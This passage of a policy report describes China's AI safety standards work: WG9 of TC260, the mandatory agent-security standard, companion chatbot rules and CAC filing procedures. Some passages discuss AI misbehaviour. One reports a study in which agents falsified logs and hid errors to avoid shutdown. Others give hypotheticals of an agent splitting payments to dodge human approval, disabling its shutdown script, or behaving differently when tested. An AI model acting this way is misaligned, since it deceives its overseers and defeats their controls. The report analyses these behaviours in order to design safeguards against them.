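| Usual wait before it takes effect | Six months | One year |

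A firm can suggest a mandatory standard to SAC, which decides with the ministries whether to take it up. SAC then assigns projects to departments, often in batches. In one notice, SAC (国家标准委, 2026) assigned 48 mandatory projects and told the departments to consult widely and keep strictly to schedule.

Under the 2020 measures, a department that applies for a standard has to identify who will enforce it and which law or rule allows them to punish a violation. For a public chatbot, the CAC can cite its own measures on generative AI. It is less clear what a department would cite for a model that a developer is still testing in-house.

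Every requirement in a mandatory standard must also be verifiable and practicable. That would exclude most of the framework's countermeasures for frontier risks until someone makes them specific enough to test.

Companies still write much of the text. China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms operator, leads the drafting of the CAC's mandatory standard on agents, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026). A firm can therefore lead the writing of a mandatory standard, though only the state can start one. Che and colleagues describe a committee's work on mandatory standards as technical advice rather than delegated lawmaking.

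The foreword of a mandatory standard names the responsible department but not the drafting organisations or individual drafters, so a reader who has only the final text could easily conclude that no company was involved. The explanatory document that accompanies the public draft must list both the organisations and the individuals, and once the standard is published, anyone can look them up on the national standards platform.

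The 2020 measures also bar drafters from the technical review and make no exception for committee members. Che and colleagues write that drafters on a committee do vote, so practice may be looser than the rule.

### WG9

TC260 announced WG9 on 20 March 2026. Until then, a group on emerging technologies had handled most of TC260's AI safety work, alongside subjects such as quantum computing. WG9's mandate is to study the state of AI safety standards, propose a system of standards, and write them.

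Its chair is Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which ran the self-replication tests on AI agents. AI Safety in China lists four vice-chairs, all from state institutions:

- Zhang Zhen, of the emergency response centre CNCERT
- Wei Kai, of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), an MIIT think tank that tests AI models
- Sheng Xiaobao, of the Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security
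- Hou Yuanwei, of the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center

The CAC, MIIT and the police each have an institute in the leadership, while companies take part only as ordinary members. To join, an organisation must be a legal entity registered in China, accept TC260's rules and work in a related field, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened solicitation on membership* (2026).

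WG9 had 89 member organisations in April 2026. SESEC names five of them, all foreign-invested companies such as Microsoft (China), and does not list the Chinese developers. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which trains its own large models, is in the group through its director. China Mobile is almost certainly a member, because TC260's 2019 rules allowed only working-group members to draft standards. Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance are likely members, because they have helped to write other TC260 documents on AI. There is less evidence on whether DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, three of China's best-known specialist AI developers, are members.

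The group first met on 31 March in Zhuhai, where it discussed eight new proposals and five standards already under development. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reported that the second meeting, in Shanghai on 12 and 13 May, drew more than 350 people from over 200 organisations and dealt with 16 proposed standards. That is more than twice the number of members in April, so either the group had grown very quickly or it lets outsiders attend. On 18 July it met at Zhou's laboratory, and Sina's *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (2026) reported that standards for six fields would soon be open for public comment.

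On 4 April TC260 published six priorities for the year:

- classifying and grading the security of AI applications
- assessing the maturity of organisations' AI security capabilities
- companion chatbots and other human-like services
- agent safety
- AI safety guardrails
- data security and personal information protection

Judging by their titles, only agent safety and guardrails come close to misalignment, and none of the six is about weapons, deceptive models or AI that speeds up its own development. The new proposals in the spring meeting agenda from SESEC (2026) have a similar emphasis, including government use of large models, code generation, training data and the detection of AI-generated content. Zhou did call for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" at the first meeting, so the chair's interests are wider than the work plan. But for now WG9 is mostly writing standards for products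 that people already use.

### Who the drafters are

TC260's practice guide on AI application security has a list of drafting organisations that is long enough to count. The January 2026 draft names 22:

| Type | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| State bodies, institutes and laboratories | 14 | The standards institute CESI, CNCERT, the CAC's data and technology support centre, and data or information centres for health, education and emergency management |
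| State-owned banks | 2 | Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, Agricultural Bank of China |
| Technology companies | 6 | Volcano Engine (ByteDance's cloud business), Kuaishou, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Xiaomi, Ant Group |

Technology companies make up just over a quarter of the named organisations. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu are not named, but the list ends with "etc.", so they may be among the organisations left out.

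The proportions may differ in other documents. This guide covers the use of AI in every sector, which helps explain why banks and ministries' data centres were involved. A standard on training models would probably attract more developers. TC260's secretariat also organises and issues practice guides itself, so they do not go through the national procedure for project approval and review.

The guide also names 51 individual drafters without saying where they work. Two of the first nine, Zhang Zhen and Wang Zhiwei, have the same names as WG9's vice-chair from CNCERT and the official at the CAC's support centre who discussed version 3.0 of the framework. They are probably the same people, since the guide also lists both institutions. If so, a small circle of state experts works on the list of risks, the guides and the standards.

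A firm's place on such a list shows that it had access, but not that it got what it wanted. The list does not record who wrote which clause, who lost an argument, or who contributed little beyond a name. A firm that isn't listed may still have influence, since it can comment on the public draft.

Comparing a firm's comments with successive drafts would provide better evidence. The file that goes to SAC for approval includes a summary of the comments, and for a mandatory standard it must also show how the drafters dealt with them. But neither the 2020 nor the 2022 measures require anyone to publish that summary. Judging by the guide, large technology companies regularly take part in a process where state bodies outnumber them, but it is unclear how much of any text comes from the companies.

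### What a firm gets for its trouble

The most certain benefit of joining the drafting group is seeing each version as the group writes it, while outsiders wait for the public draft. A recommended standard usually takes effect six months after publication, so a participant could have a year's head start on adapting its product.

Influence over thresholds could matter more. The practice guide advises developers to retune a model that narrowly misses its planned level of safety and to redesign one that misses by a wide margin, but it doesn't define either margin. If a later standard does, whoever supplies the numbers will affect which firms face an expensive redesign. Large developers are well placed to supply them because they have test results from their own products, and a regulator may have few other figures to use.

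Drafting also gives a company standing with its regulators. Its engineers work alongside staff from CNCERT and the CAC's technical centre, and learn what worries them. At the spring plenary, Huawei's chief AI security expert and an executive from the security company NSFOCUS spoke in the same session as the deputy director of the CAC who chairs TC260. These contacts don't guarantee lenient treatment, but they mean Huawei already knows whom to contact when it has a problem with a requirement.

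Regulators also benefit, because the companies know how their models work and which tests are feasible. A standard written without the companies might set stricter requirements but be impossible to apply.

### Where the procedure goes wrong

People have long complained that the process is slow. In its 2015 plan to reform the system, the State Council admitted that standards were missing, out of date and lagging behind the economy's needs. Time limits are now tighter, but a recommended standard can still take two years to reach SAC, and developers may release several generations of models in that time. At the 2026 plenary of TC28, the information technology committee, the head of SAC and an MIIT vice minister both called for faster revision of standards, according to SESEC's *Summary of China’s SAC/TC28 Standards Week of 2026* (2026).

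TC260's main way to move faster is to publish a less formal document first. Government agencies began issuing warnings in February 2026, as the AI agent OpenClaw spread quickly in China. By early April, TC260 had released a draft practice guide on how to install, configure, use and remove the agent, AI Safety in China reported. The guide was quick to produce because it skipped most of the steps that let outsiders object. Skipping them seems reasonable for advice on installing software, but less so if a regulator starts testing firms against the document.

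Drafters can also move too early. SESEC reports that some participants in the agent project worry a mandatory standard will hinder innovation while the technology is immature and the definition of an "intelligent agent" is unclear. The unclear definition is the more serious problem, because firms need to know whether a binding rule covers their product. Immaturity is a weaker objection to requirements such as human intervention in high-risk operations and an emergency shutdown, which do not depend on how an agent works internally. The procedure gives some protection against haste, since the department must hold another public consultation if the requirements change substantially and can propose ending the project if serious problems emerge.

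The companion chatbot standard had a different timing problem. TC260 was developing it alongside the CAC's measures on the same services so that the two would match. But the CAC issued the final measures in April 2026, and the draft standard now needs major revision to fit them. WG9's leaders expect approval in April 2027, a year after the measures it is meant to support.

A second criticism is that large firms can write rules to suit themselves. They can bring the first draft, supply the test data and, if they have a committee seat, vote on their own text. A company with thousands of engineers can also spare some for a meeting every two months, while a start-up might drop out after missing two. Even a demanding standard could suit Alibaba or Huawei if it requires large compliance teams that smaller rivals can't afford.

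The public comment period, the duty to give reasons for rejecting a comment, and the fair competition check before approval all limit what a firm can do alone. So does the role of state institutes, which hold most of the places on the practice guide's list and all four vice-chair positions in WG9. These limits work less well when firms agree, for instance that a test for deceptive behaviour would be too expensive. The state institutes would then have to insist on the test, and they would need enough expertise of their own to show that it is feasible.

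The third problem is overlap between committees. MIIT's founding plan for its AI committee, TC1, covers risk identification, safety governance, data security and information security, and WG9 also covers much of this. TechNode's *China’s Ministry of Industry and Information Technology establishes AI Standardization Technical Committee* (2024) reports that TC1's 41 members include executives or senior managers from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. Large firms can therefore work in both systems and take a proposal to whichever committee seems more receptive, while smaller firms may struggle to follow either system.

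Officials have tried to coordinate the work, partly through the 2024 joint guidelines. The plan for MIIT's committee also puts its secretariat at CAICT, where WG9's vice-chair Wei Kai works. If departments disagree over a national standard, SAC mediates, and unresolved disputes go to a coordination body under the State Council. SAC also checks national standards for duplicates, but MIIT approves its own industry standards, so a developer could still face two definitions of the same risk.

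## Standards being drafted for agents, companion chatbots and AI applications

Definitions are already a problem in WG9's most important project, a mandatory national standard on the security of agent applications. The CAC had proposed it by April 2026, and SAC (国家标准委, 2026) approved it on 27 June. The project was listed first in a batch of 29 mandatory standards, which also covers unrelated products such as electric wheelchairs.

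SAC gave the project 18 months, the longest schedule in the batch but shorter than the 24 months the rules allow. A finished text should reach SAC by the end of 2027. If approval takes two months and the standard takes effect a year later, as is usual for mandatory standards, firms might not have to comply until early 2029.

The drafters are China Mobile, the standards institute CESI and the emergency response centre CNCERT. They must also produce an English version, the only translation SAC ordered for the batch. Xinhua's *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (2026) describes the project partly as a bid for influence over international rules on agents, which may explain the translation.

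WG9 discussed the standard at its July meeting, but there was no sign of a public draft by early December 2026. SESEC's spring summary of the proposal is still the best guide to its contents. The standard would apply to agents that run on phones, computers and wearables, or in the cloud, and can call system or local tools to carry out a user's request. Manufacturers, developers and operators would all have duties, from design to maintenance.

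According to Xinhua, the standard focuses on products and services for the public and will give regulators a legal basis for supervision, market access and testing. It therefore probably doesn't cover agents that a laboratory uses internally to write code or run experiments.

### Which provisions would restrain a misaligned agent

An agent may do harm because a criminal has hijacked it, it has misunderstood its user, or it pursues its task by means nobody approved. Limiting its permissions limits the harm it can do in all three cases, so some ordinary cybersecurity controls would also restrain a misaligned agent, as long as the agent can't alter them. The table covers the provisions in SESEC's summary.

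| Provision | Use in ordinary cybersecurity | Effect on a misaligned agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Shows which agent is acting | Weak; mainly helps investigators afterwards |
| System permissions | Keep a program away from data and functions it doesn't need | Strong, unless the agent can grant itself more |
| Tool calls | Block unsafe tools | Strong against forbidden tools, weak against misuse of permitted ones |
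| Data collection and use | Protects privacy | Slight |
| Human intervention in high-risk operations | Catches fraud and mistakes | Strong, if the person sees a true account of the operation |
| Input and output protection | Filters malicious instructions and harmful output | Slight, because there may be no malicious instruction to filter |
| Logs and monitoring | Help to detect and investigate attacks | Strong, if the agent can't edit the logs |
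| Blocking of anomalies and emergency shutdown | Contains an attack | Strong, if it works in time and the agent can't interfere |

Whether a human intervenes depends on who decides that an operation is high-risk. If a phone agent needs its user's approval for any payment above 1,000 yuan, it could split a 1,200-yuan purchase into three payments of 400 yuan and avoid the approval step. To prevent this, the standard would need to require the system around the agent, rather than the agent itself, to count related operations together.

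Researchers from China Mobile and Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications tested ten frontier models as agents in dilemmas where only a malicious action would complete the task. AI Safety in China reports that eight of the models misbehaved more than 65% of the time. When agents detected a possible shutdown, they falsified logs and hid errors to keep operating. Stronger reasoning didn't reduce the misbehaviour, which was more often open, rationalised rule-breaking than strategic deception.

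The lead drafter therefore has good reason to require operators to store logs where the agent can't change them. This requirement would also be easy to test. A tester could give an agent the means to edit its log, then check whether the stored copy had changed.

All these provisions govern the application built around the model. None of the headings covers how developers train the model or whether it behaves differently when it detects a test. Xinhua lists "intent deviation" (意图偏离) among the risks that prompted the standard, alongside data leaks, uncontrolled permissions and misuse of tools. The phrase could refer to misalignment, but it could equally mean that an agent has misread a request or that an attacker has redirected it. A clause on intent deviation would need to specify which of these a test should try to provoke.

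Other documents may fill some of the gaps. A proposal from TC260's data security group would require checks each time an agent retrieves data, calls a tool or writes to its long-term memory, with double human verification for some high-risk operations. Soon after SAC approved the mandatory project, TC260 also published draft security requirements for how agents interact with each other and with external tools, according to MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard*. TC260's report on agents proposed eight new standards and prioritized six for the next year or two. The first of the six is a basic security framework, and others cover testing and groups of agents that work together. The drafters can also draw on framework 3.0's agent appendix, which came out after the project began.

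China Mobile is also working on tests. In July 2026, *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposed 55 metrics in four dimensions to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the international body that writes internet protocols. All four named authors work for China Mobile. The paper is a draft that expires in January 2027 and may have no connection with the mandatory standard, but the company will have metrics ready when the Chinese drafters need some.

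### What counts as an agent

The definition of an agent was in dispute when SESEC reported on the proposal in April. In May the CAC, the state planning agency and MIIT defined the term in their guidelines on agents. Zhao Jingwu's *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务* (2026), a column in the *Legal Daily*, quotes their definition of an agent as an intelligent system capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution.

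It is unclear whether a system needs all five abilities to count as an agent. For example, a coding assistant might run commands on a programmer's computer but keep no memory between sessions. It falls within the scope SESEC describes because it calls local tools, but its maker could argue that it isn't an agent under the May definition because it has no memory. Testing for tool use seems better for a binding rule, because an inspector can see whether a program calls tools and much of the danger comes from those calls.

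Zhao Jingwu also points out that the industry's technology, business models and division of labour have yet to settle. The division of labour affects who has to comply. A phone maker's assistant might use a second company's model to operate a third company's payment app, and any of the three could be able to stop a bad payment. The proposal gives duties to manufacturers, developers and operators, and the final text will have to divide those duties among them.

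The case for acting early is also strong. Zhao Zhiguo, a former chief engineer of MIIT, warned at a security conference that agents which make their own decisions may depart from human expectations, with unpredictable results. Xinhua's *筑牢智能体发展安全防线* (2026) reports that Zhao wants graded management of high-risk agents and clear responsibilities at each stage of their development and use. But for details such as how to assess an agent's security, Zhao recommended faster work on industry and association standards, which are not binding, so taking the danger seriously does not have to mean favoring a mandatory standard.

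Large firms say they already have many of the proposed controls. In Science and Technology Daily's *热点回应丨智能体进入“联网时代”？* (2026), Tencent vice-president Zhu Dianjun says the company clearly limits an agent's identity and permissions, records everything it does, automatically blocks dangerous operations, and can intervene or stop it at any time. These controls are close to the CAC's list. On 4 November 2026, 20 organisations including CAICT, Huawei, Tencent, Ant and Alibaba launched a voluntary convention on agents that also calls for monitoring and automatic cut-offs. If Tencent's controls work as described, large firms could already meet much of the standard.

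The standard may also be used to assess agents for filing. According to Zhao Jingwu, China's new national informatisation plan calls for better assessment and filing of agents, on-device models and humanlike services. If the CAC extends filing to agents, it will need requirements to check them against, and the mandatory standard is the obvious choice.

### Companion chatbots

WG9's other mandatory project covers humanlike interactive services, mainly companion chatbots, and shows what happens when a standard and its parent regulation develop together. The CAC and four other agencies issued the final measures on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. AI Safety in China compared them with the draft of December 2025 and found three large changes:

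- The draft covered all humanlike AI. The final measures cover only services that provide "continuous emotional interaction", and exempt tutoring bots and productivity assistants.
- The draft required a person to take over the conversation in high-risk situations, such as when a user showed signs of suicidal thinking. Providers now have to take "necessary intervention measures", including offering help, and contact a guardian or emergency contact.
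- The draft required a single mode for minors. Providers now need separate modes for different age groups and parental consent for users under 14, and may not offer virtual partners or family members to any minor.

Each change affects what a tester should look for. Human takeover is fairly easy to check, because the tester can send a suicidal message and see whether a person answers. The CAC's softer requirement of "necessary" intervention is much vaguer, so the drafters of the standard will probably have to define it.

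The proposed standard has a basic and an enhanced level, and covers data security, content safety and risk management. SESEC reports debates over users' overreliance on AI, child protection, control over deleting a chatbot's memories, and whether the classification is detailed enough. Providers have had to follow the measures since July without the standard to guide them.

Most of these harms can come from a chatbot that works as its developer intended, including one designed to keep lonely users talking. A chatbot that learned to manipulate users against its developer's wishes would be misaligned. Tests for excessive reliance might catch it, but they would show only the effect on the user, not whether the developer or the model caused it.

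### Grading an AI application

On 15 July 2026, TC260 released a draft recommended standard on classifying and grading the security of AI applications. It gives developers and operators a method for assigning the five grades that the governance framework introduced. According to China Briefing (2026), the method has two stages.

The firm first classifies the application by its sector, its task (such as generating content, supporting decisions or autonomous control), and how capable and autonomous it is. The firm then estimates how likely each risk is and how serious the result would be. An appendix lists risks in five domains: cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition and derivative risks, and ethics. The whole application receives the highest applicable grade of five: low, general, relatively serious, major or extraordinarily major.

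One version of a hypothetical hospital assistant drafts notes and suggests treatments, which a doctor then signs. A second version can also change the rate of an infusion pump without asking. The levels below are illustrative, and a real assessor might choose others.

| Risk domain | Doctor signs everything | Assistant also controls the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber systems | General: an intruder disrupts record-keeping | Relatively serious: an intruder can reach the pump |
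| Information | Relatively serious: patient records leak | Relatively serious: patient records leak |
| Physical world | General: a doctor signs off a wrong dose | Major: a wrong rate kills a patient before anyone notices |
| Cognition and derivative risks | General: doctors stop checking the drafts | General: doctors stop checking the drafts |
| Ethics | General: advice is worse for some groups of patients | General: advice is worse for some groups of patients |
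| **Overall grade** | **Relatively serious** | **Major** |

Both versions belong to the same sector, but the task changes from decision support to autonomous control. One of the five entries is enough to make the second version "major", whereas averaging them would have hidden the danger.

The hospital could lower the grade by requiring a nurse to approve every change to the pump. China Briefing advises companies to design products and human oversight around a target level in this way. That should make products safer if the oversight is real, but a nurse approving 300 changes in a shift probably won't check them properly.

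The method works less well for misalignment because it requires a probability estimate. A hospital can measure how often an assistant gets a dose wrong, but estimates of how often it would deceive its users are much less reliable because the model may detect the test. The draft also grades applications rather than models, so it is of little use for frontier models still in testing.

The deadline for comments on the draft was probably 13 September 2026, because TC260 normally allows 60 days and that date is exactly 60 days after 15 July 2026. China Briefing and Digital Policy Alert both give the year as 2027, and China Briefing takes the 14-month window as a sign that TC260 expects a lot of comments. The two trackers may have copied the same mistake, possibly from the official notice. If the deadline was in 2026, a firm that planned around the later date has already missed the consultation.

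The grades have no consequences of their own yet. China Briefing suggests that regulators could later attach stricter filing, assessment or licensing requirements to the higher levels, and that state-owned companies may ask for conformity in tenders before it becomes a legal requirement. Sector documents will give firms guidance for particular industries. On 18 July, WG9's members voted on whether to move six of them to public comment, covering broadcasting, education, finance, health, emergency management and government services. Sina describes them as guiding technical documents, so they will rank below recommended standards.

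The likely drafters have worked together before. Institutions from five of the six sectors helped draft TC260's January practice guide on AI application security. According to China Briefing, TC260 invited participants in July to draft sector documents for finance, health care and broadcasting. If these are the same documents, firms that accepted joined after WG9 already had texts to vote on.

### Guides for urgent problems

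TC260 issues a practice guide when it can't wait for a standard, as it did for the agent OpenClaw. On 5 February 2026, MIIT's vulnerability database published a warning that some versions of OpenClaw carried relatively high security risks. In mid-March CNCERT warned of malicious plugins, known vulnerabilities, instructions the agent might misread, and hidden commands in web pages that could make it leak data. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "safe lobster farming manual", which got more than a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu, according to AI Safety in China. TC260's draft guide followed about two months after the first warning.

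The guide's topics include choosing a cloud environment to run the agent in. A cloud provider can isolate an agent from its user's files and other accounts, which limits the damage it can do, whatever the cause. The advice is for people who deploy OpenClaw and does little to change the model behind it. Of CNCERT's four warnings, only the one about misread instructions is close to misalignment, and even that may be due to poor comprehension.

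TC260's September 2025 guide to emergency response is for companies that provide AI services. It sorts incidents into three classes: content security, data security (including leaks and poisoned data) and cyberattack (including tampering with a model). Companies rate an incident from level 1, the most severe, to level 4, based on the importance of the affected services and data, the business loss and the harm to society. A hospital would therefore rate an accident with its assistant on this four-level scale, which is separate from the five-level scale it would use to grade the assistant itself.

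The guide sets out four stages of work:

1. Before an incident, the company forms a response team, runs drills and keeps its test sets up to date.
2. In normal operation, it monitors the model's inputs, outputs and parameters, as well as system traffic, with automatic alerts.
3. When something goes wrong, it classifies the incident, contains it, for example by suspending the service or retraining the model, and reports significant cases to regulators.
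4. Afterwards, it investigates and revises its plans.

These steps would also suit an incident with a misaligned agent, but the incident would not fit any of the three classes. AI Safety in China found no mention of loss of control in the guide. If an agent disabled its own shutdown script, there might be no illegal content, no data leak and no outside attacker, so the company could reasonably conclude it had nothing to report. TC260 could fix this fairly quickly by adding a class for an agent's own behaviour.

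## How a company files an algorithm or a generative AI service

The emergency guide applies to services that are already running. Before launching a service, a company usually has to go through the CAC's filing (*bei'an*, 备案) procedures. For an algorithm, filing is close to a simple notification, but for a generative AI service it works more like a licence, because officials can test the model and the company waits for a filing number before opening the service to the public.

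### The three instruments

The CAC built this regime in three steps, each time with other departments. The first was a set of provisions on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022. The law firm Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026) lists the five kinds of algorithm they cover: those that generate content, personalise it, rank it, filter search results, or make dispatch decisions. Many of the duties protect consumers. For example, a shop may not use a customer's habits to charge an unreasonably different price, and users must be able to turn off personalised recommendations. The provisions also set up the filing system for algorithms.

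The second regulation, in force since January 2023, covers "deep synthesis", meaning AI-generated text, speech, music, images and virtual people. It extended the filing requirement to "technical supporters", the companies that supply the technology behind someone else's service. For example, the operator of an AI dubbing app and the company that supplies its voice model may both have to file.

The interim measures on generative AI followed in August 2023. The CAC's first draft had been much stricter. Teng (2023) quotes Jeremy Daum, who runs the site China Law Translate, as saying that many of the strictest controls were relaxed to promote the industry. Article 17 of the final measures requires some providers to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms. It doesn't describe the separate filing for models, which the CAC developed in practice. This is one reason people confuse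 the two filings.

### The trigger

All three instruments require providers of services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" (具有舆论属性或者社会动员能力) to file. The CAC and the Ministry of Public Security explained the phrase in their 2018 rules on security assessments for online services. Those rules list forums, blogs, chat rooms, public accounts, short video and live streaming, along with any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or could mobilise people to do something specific.

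The filing duty clearly covers a news feed and probably doesn't cover a tool that predicts crop yields. A chatbot is a less clear case because it responds to users individually, but it can generate a thousand different posts supporting a boycott. In practice, developers of general-purpose public chatbots assume the duty applies to them.

Whether a company has to file depends on whether its service can spread content to the public, rather than on what the model can do. A company must file a weak chatbot it offers to the public, but not a much stronger model that finds software vulnerabilities if only the developer's own staff use it.

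### Three procedures that are easy to confuse

English sources also use "registration" inconsistently. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) uses it for the full filing of a model, while other English sources use it only for a lighter local procedure, as the table below does. The table's entries on algorithm filing follow the 2022 provisions, and its entries on the other two procedures describe common practice, which varies between provinces.

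| | Algorithm filing | Generative AI service filing | Registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | An algorithm used in a service | A model that a company offers to the public | An app or function that calls a filed model |
| Documents | Details of the provider, the service and the algorithm type; a self-assessment report; a text for publication | Application form, security self-assessment, user agreement, data-labelling rules, list of blocked keywords, set of test questions | A shorter form, proof of which filed model the app uses, an account of the app's own safeguards |
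| Who handles it | Provincial offices and the national CAC, through one online system | The provincial office, then the national CAC | The local office |
| Official testing | Mainly a review of documents | Officials at both levels can question the model | The local office may try the app |
| Duration | Up to 30 working days | No legal deadline; commonly three to six months | No national deadline; usually weeks |
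| Public record | An online entry with a number | The model, the company and a number in a public list | A number in a public list |

A company can legally file an algorithm after launch. The 2022 provisions give it ten working days from the start of the service to submit its documents, and ten working days to report any later change to them. Many companies file earlier because app stores may ask for the filing number. The public entry describes in general terms what the algorithm does and how it works, so users can learn from it that the algorithm exists, but an outside researcher would learn little.

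The file for a generative AI service gives officials much more information. In the self-assessment, the company reports how its training data, safeguards and model's answers compare with TC260's basic security requirements, which set the pass marks. The provincial office reviews the file and tests the model through an account or interface that the company provides. It then passes the case to the national CAC, which can test the model again and send back questions.

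According to a July 2024 *Financial Times* report, officials asked models long lists of questions, many about political subjects and Xi Jinping. An employee of one Hangzhou company said the auditors worked from its conference room. The company failed the first time, was not told clearly why, asked its competitors what might have gone wrong, and passed on the second attempt after months of work. This is one firm's account from early in the regime, and later applicants have had a more complete standard to prepare from.

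Registration is for companies that build on another company's filed model. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) describes it as the route for applications or functions that "directly call" a filed model. A travel agency that connects its app to Alibaba's filed Qwen model would fit that description. If the agency downloaded an open-weight version and retrained it on its own data, it would be running a different model from the one Alibaba filed, and might need a full filing. No national rule sets how much retraining triggers a full filing, so the agency would be wise to ask the local office first.

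### How many services have filed

The CAC publishes its lists every few months. The table combines figures from MLex with those from two Digital Policy Alert entries. *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* covers January and February 2026, and the second entry covers March and April. The totals before and after 2025 come from adding and subtracting those figures.

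| Period | New filings | Total filings | New registrations | Total registrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the end of 2024 | | 302 | | 105 |
| 2025 | 446 | 748 | 330 | 435 |
| January–February 2026 | 48 | 796 | 46 | 481 |
| March–April 2026 | 72 | 868 | 49 | 530 |

At the pace of those four months, the number of filings would have passed 1,000 in September 2026. The CAC has also started listing models that run on a phone rather than on a server. It announced seven such filings in July, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026).

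Fewer firms use the lighter procedure than the full filing, which is odd because China must have far more apps built on DeepSeek or Qwen than companies with a model of their own. Either many firms change a model enough to need the full filing, or many apps never register. Unregistered apps probably account for a lot of the gap, given how many products the CAC has acted against this year.

Filings are also spread unevenly across provinces. By January 2026, Beijing had more than 200 filed models, about 30% of the national total, and 147 registered applications. Its officials have seen many more models than officials in most other provinces, so a company filing elsewhere may deal with less experienced officials.

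### One chatbot from finished model to launch

Suppose a company in Chengdu has trained its own language model and wants to release a general-purpose chatbot. The timeline is invented, but the total wait is within the usual range.

| Week | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company finishes training the model. |
| 1–5 | Staff test the model, write the self-assessment and compile the keyword list and test questions. |
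| 6 | The company submits the file to the Sichuan office of the CAC, with a test account. |
| 7–9 | Officials review the file and ask where one large set of forum posts came from. |
| 10–12 | The company can't show that it obtained the posts lawfully. It replaces them, retrains part of the model and repeats its tests. |
| 13 | The Sichuan office sends the case to the national CAC. The company submits its algorithm filing in parallel. |
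| 14–18 | The CAC tests the model and finds that it gives prohibited answers when a user rephrases a political question. |
| 19–20 | The company adjusts its filters and runs the tests again. |
| 23 | The CAC accepts the filing and issues a number. The algorithm number has already arrived. |
| 24 | The chatbot opens to the public and displays the model's name and number. |
| By about week 34 | The service appears in the CAC's next published list. |

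The company waits 17 weeks between submitting its file and receiving the number. Engineers can fix a problem with the filters in days because the filters sit around the model, but a problem with the training data may force the company to retrain the model. A sensible developer therefore starts recording its data sources long before it applies.

If the company had used a model Alibaba had already filed, it could have skipped the retraining and the national stage, and perhaps launched in week 6 or 8. This gives start-ups a good reason to build on a large developer's model. It also means local offices may register hundreds of apps without examining the model behind them.

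The company would probably have a better model in training by week 24. It has to report significant changes to its filing, but the rules don't clearly define when a new version counts as a new model. Developers could hardly operate if every update needed another 17 weeks, but if updates were never retested, the test results would soon apply only to a model that nobody was using.

### Delay, refusal and penalties

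The CAC publishes the names of services that pass and not of those that fail, so there is no reliable refusal rate. For algorithms, the 2022 provisions allow officials to turn down an incomplete file, and they must give their reasons within 30 working days. Generative AI services have more ways to fail. The likely problems follow from the documents and tests:

- prohibited answers, especially when a user rephrases a question or spreads it over several messages
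- filters so strict that the model refuses harmless questions
- training data whose origin or legality the company can't show
- a keyword list or set of test questions that leaves out whole subjects
- a description of the service that doesn't match the product officials try

A company can register an app only if the model underneath it has been filed. It therefore can't register an app that passes users' questions to an unfiled foreign model, such as an American one, however good the app's own filters are.

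The fines for failing to file are small. Under the 2022 provisions, regulators first warn the company and order it to correct the failure. If it refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend updates to the service and impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000). They can also cancel a filing obtained with false documents. The interim measures on generative AI refer first to the penalties in other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law, and otherwise allow regulators to suspend the service. A large provider would fear suspension more than a fine, since even the maximum fine is tiny compared with what it spends on engineers.

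Regulators enforce the rules partly through campaigns. Merits & Tree report that by July 2026, the first phase of a CAC campaign against abuses of AI had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information. The number of products is about ten times the number of services and apps on the CAC's lists in April. It covers several kinds of violation, so it doesn't show how many of the products had launched without filing, but it suggests that many small products reach the public before their makers deal with the regulator.

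### Who falls outside

The interim measures apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other institutions that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. Daum described the exemption as a dramatic narrowing of the draft's scope.

A laboratory can therefore train a model, test it and use it to write the laboratory's own code without filing, so the procedure does not cover the riskiest uses of a frontier model before release. A bank that gives an assistant only to its employees is also exempt, but it loses the exemption if it puts the same assistant in its customer app.

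Sales to other businesses are harder to classify. The measures count a company as a provider even if it offers its model only through a programming interface. A developer that sells a factory access to its model for internal use could argue that no member of the public receives the service, but that argument fails if the factory's customers can talk to the model.

A Chinese company that offers a chatbot only abroad also falls outside the measures, because its users are not the public in mainland China. Laws on data and technology exports may still apply to it, as may the rules of the country where its users live. The measures do cover a foreign company's service to users in mainland China, and the CAC can ask other agencies to block the service.

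Open weights fit this scheme poorly because the measures regulate services, and a file of parameters that anyone can download is arguably not a service. A laboratory that only published weights would therefore have a reasonable case for not filing. A developer that runs a public chatbot has to file it. The main Chinese developers offer both a chatbot and downloadable weights, and they file for the chatbot.

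### What the regulator learns about a model

Officials learn from a generative AI filing where the training data came from, how workers labelled it, which words the service blocks, and how the model answers several kinds of question. A named company vouches for all this in writing. The interim measures let officials ask for more during an inspection, including the size and type of the training data and an explanation of the algorithm.

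The filing gives regulators a lot of information about content control but little about the model's abilities. None of the usual documents requires the developer to measure whether the model could help a chemist make a nerve agent or could break into a company's network. Officials who question a chatbot through a test account also don't see how it would behave if given a week-long task and access to software tools.

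Deception is another difficulty, because some models behave differently when they recognise a test. A list of political questions from a new account is easy to recognise as one. This may not matter much for content control, because users ask similar questions and the filters work on those too, but it would be a serious problem if the CAC used the same method to look for misaligned behaviour.

The filing also covers the service only as it was at one point in time. Six months after a chatbot receives its filing number, the company might add web browsing, a payment tool and long-term memory. The chatbot might then be able to do considerably more harm while giving the same answers to the test questions. The company might have to report the change, but the original test would not have covered the new tools.

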